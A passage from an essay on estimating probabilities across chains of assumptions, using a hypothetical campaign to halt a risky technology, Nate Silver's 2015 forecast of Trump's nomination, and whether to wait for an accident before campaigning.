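There is a 1.8% chance that all four assumptions are true. If the halt then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, the campaign lowers the overall risk by 0.9 points. But in the 70% of worlds with no accident, the organisation has spent its money and the public takes later warnings less seriously. If that adds 1 point of risk in those worlds, the overall risk rises by 0.7 points, which leaves a net reduction of only 0.2. Training inspectors and drafting laws might lower the risk by 2 points in a quarter of all worlds, an overall reduction of 0.5 points, and would do hardly any harm, so the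 organisation should do that instead.

It is hard to estimate the chance of each assumption as if the earlier ones had already come true. *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 75%, because a candidate who had got that far was probably stronger than Silver had thought. One of the last two stages was also unnecessary, since Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention.

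Good news about one assumption can likewise make the others more likely. In the earlier example with five assumptions, the first might have a 30% chance and each of the others a 60% chance if those before it have come true. The chance that all five come true is then 3.9% instead of 0.24%.

Yudkowsky advises against this kind of multiplication altogether, because people can make almost anything look impossible by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate chance. That advice is hard to reconcile with his complaint that people don't keep count of their assumptions. The multiplication is valid if each chance is conditional on the earlier assumptions holding and the list allows for other routes to success. But a plan's supporters tend to leave assumptions out and its critics tend to add them, so it helps to have both groups write the list.

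The organisation should also consider waiting to campaign until an accident happens. At that point, the other three assumptions would have a 6% chance of being true, so the campaign would be worth 3 points, and there would be no risk of a false alarm. An accident has a 30% chance of happening, so a plan to wait for one is worth 0.9 points, the same as campaigning now, but without the 0.7 points of harm. This works only if the organisation can act quickly after an accident, which would be easier if it had already trained inspectors and drafted the laws.
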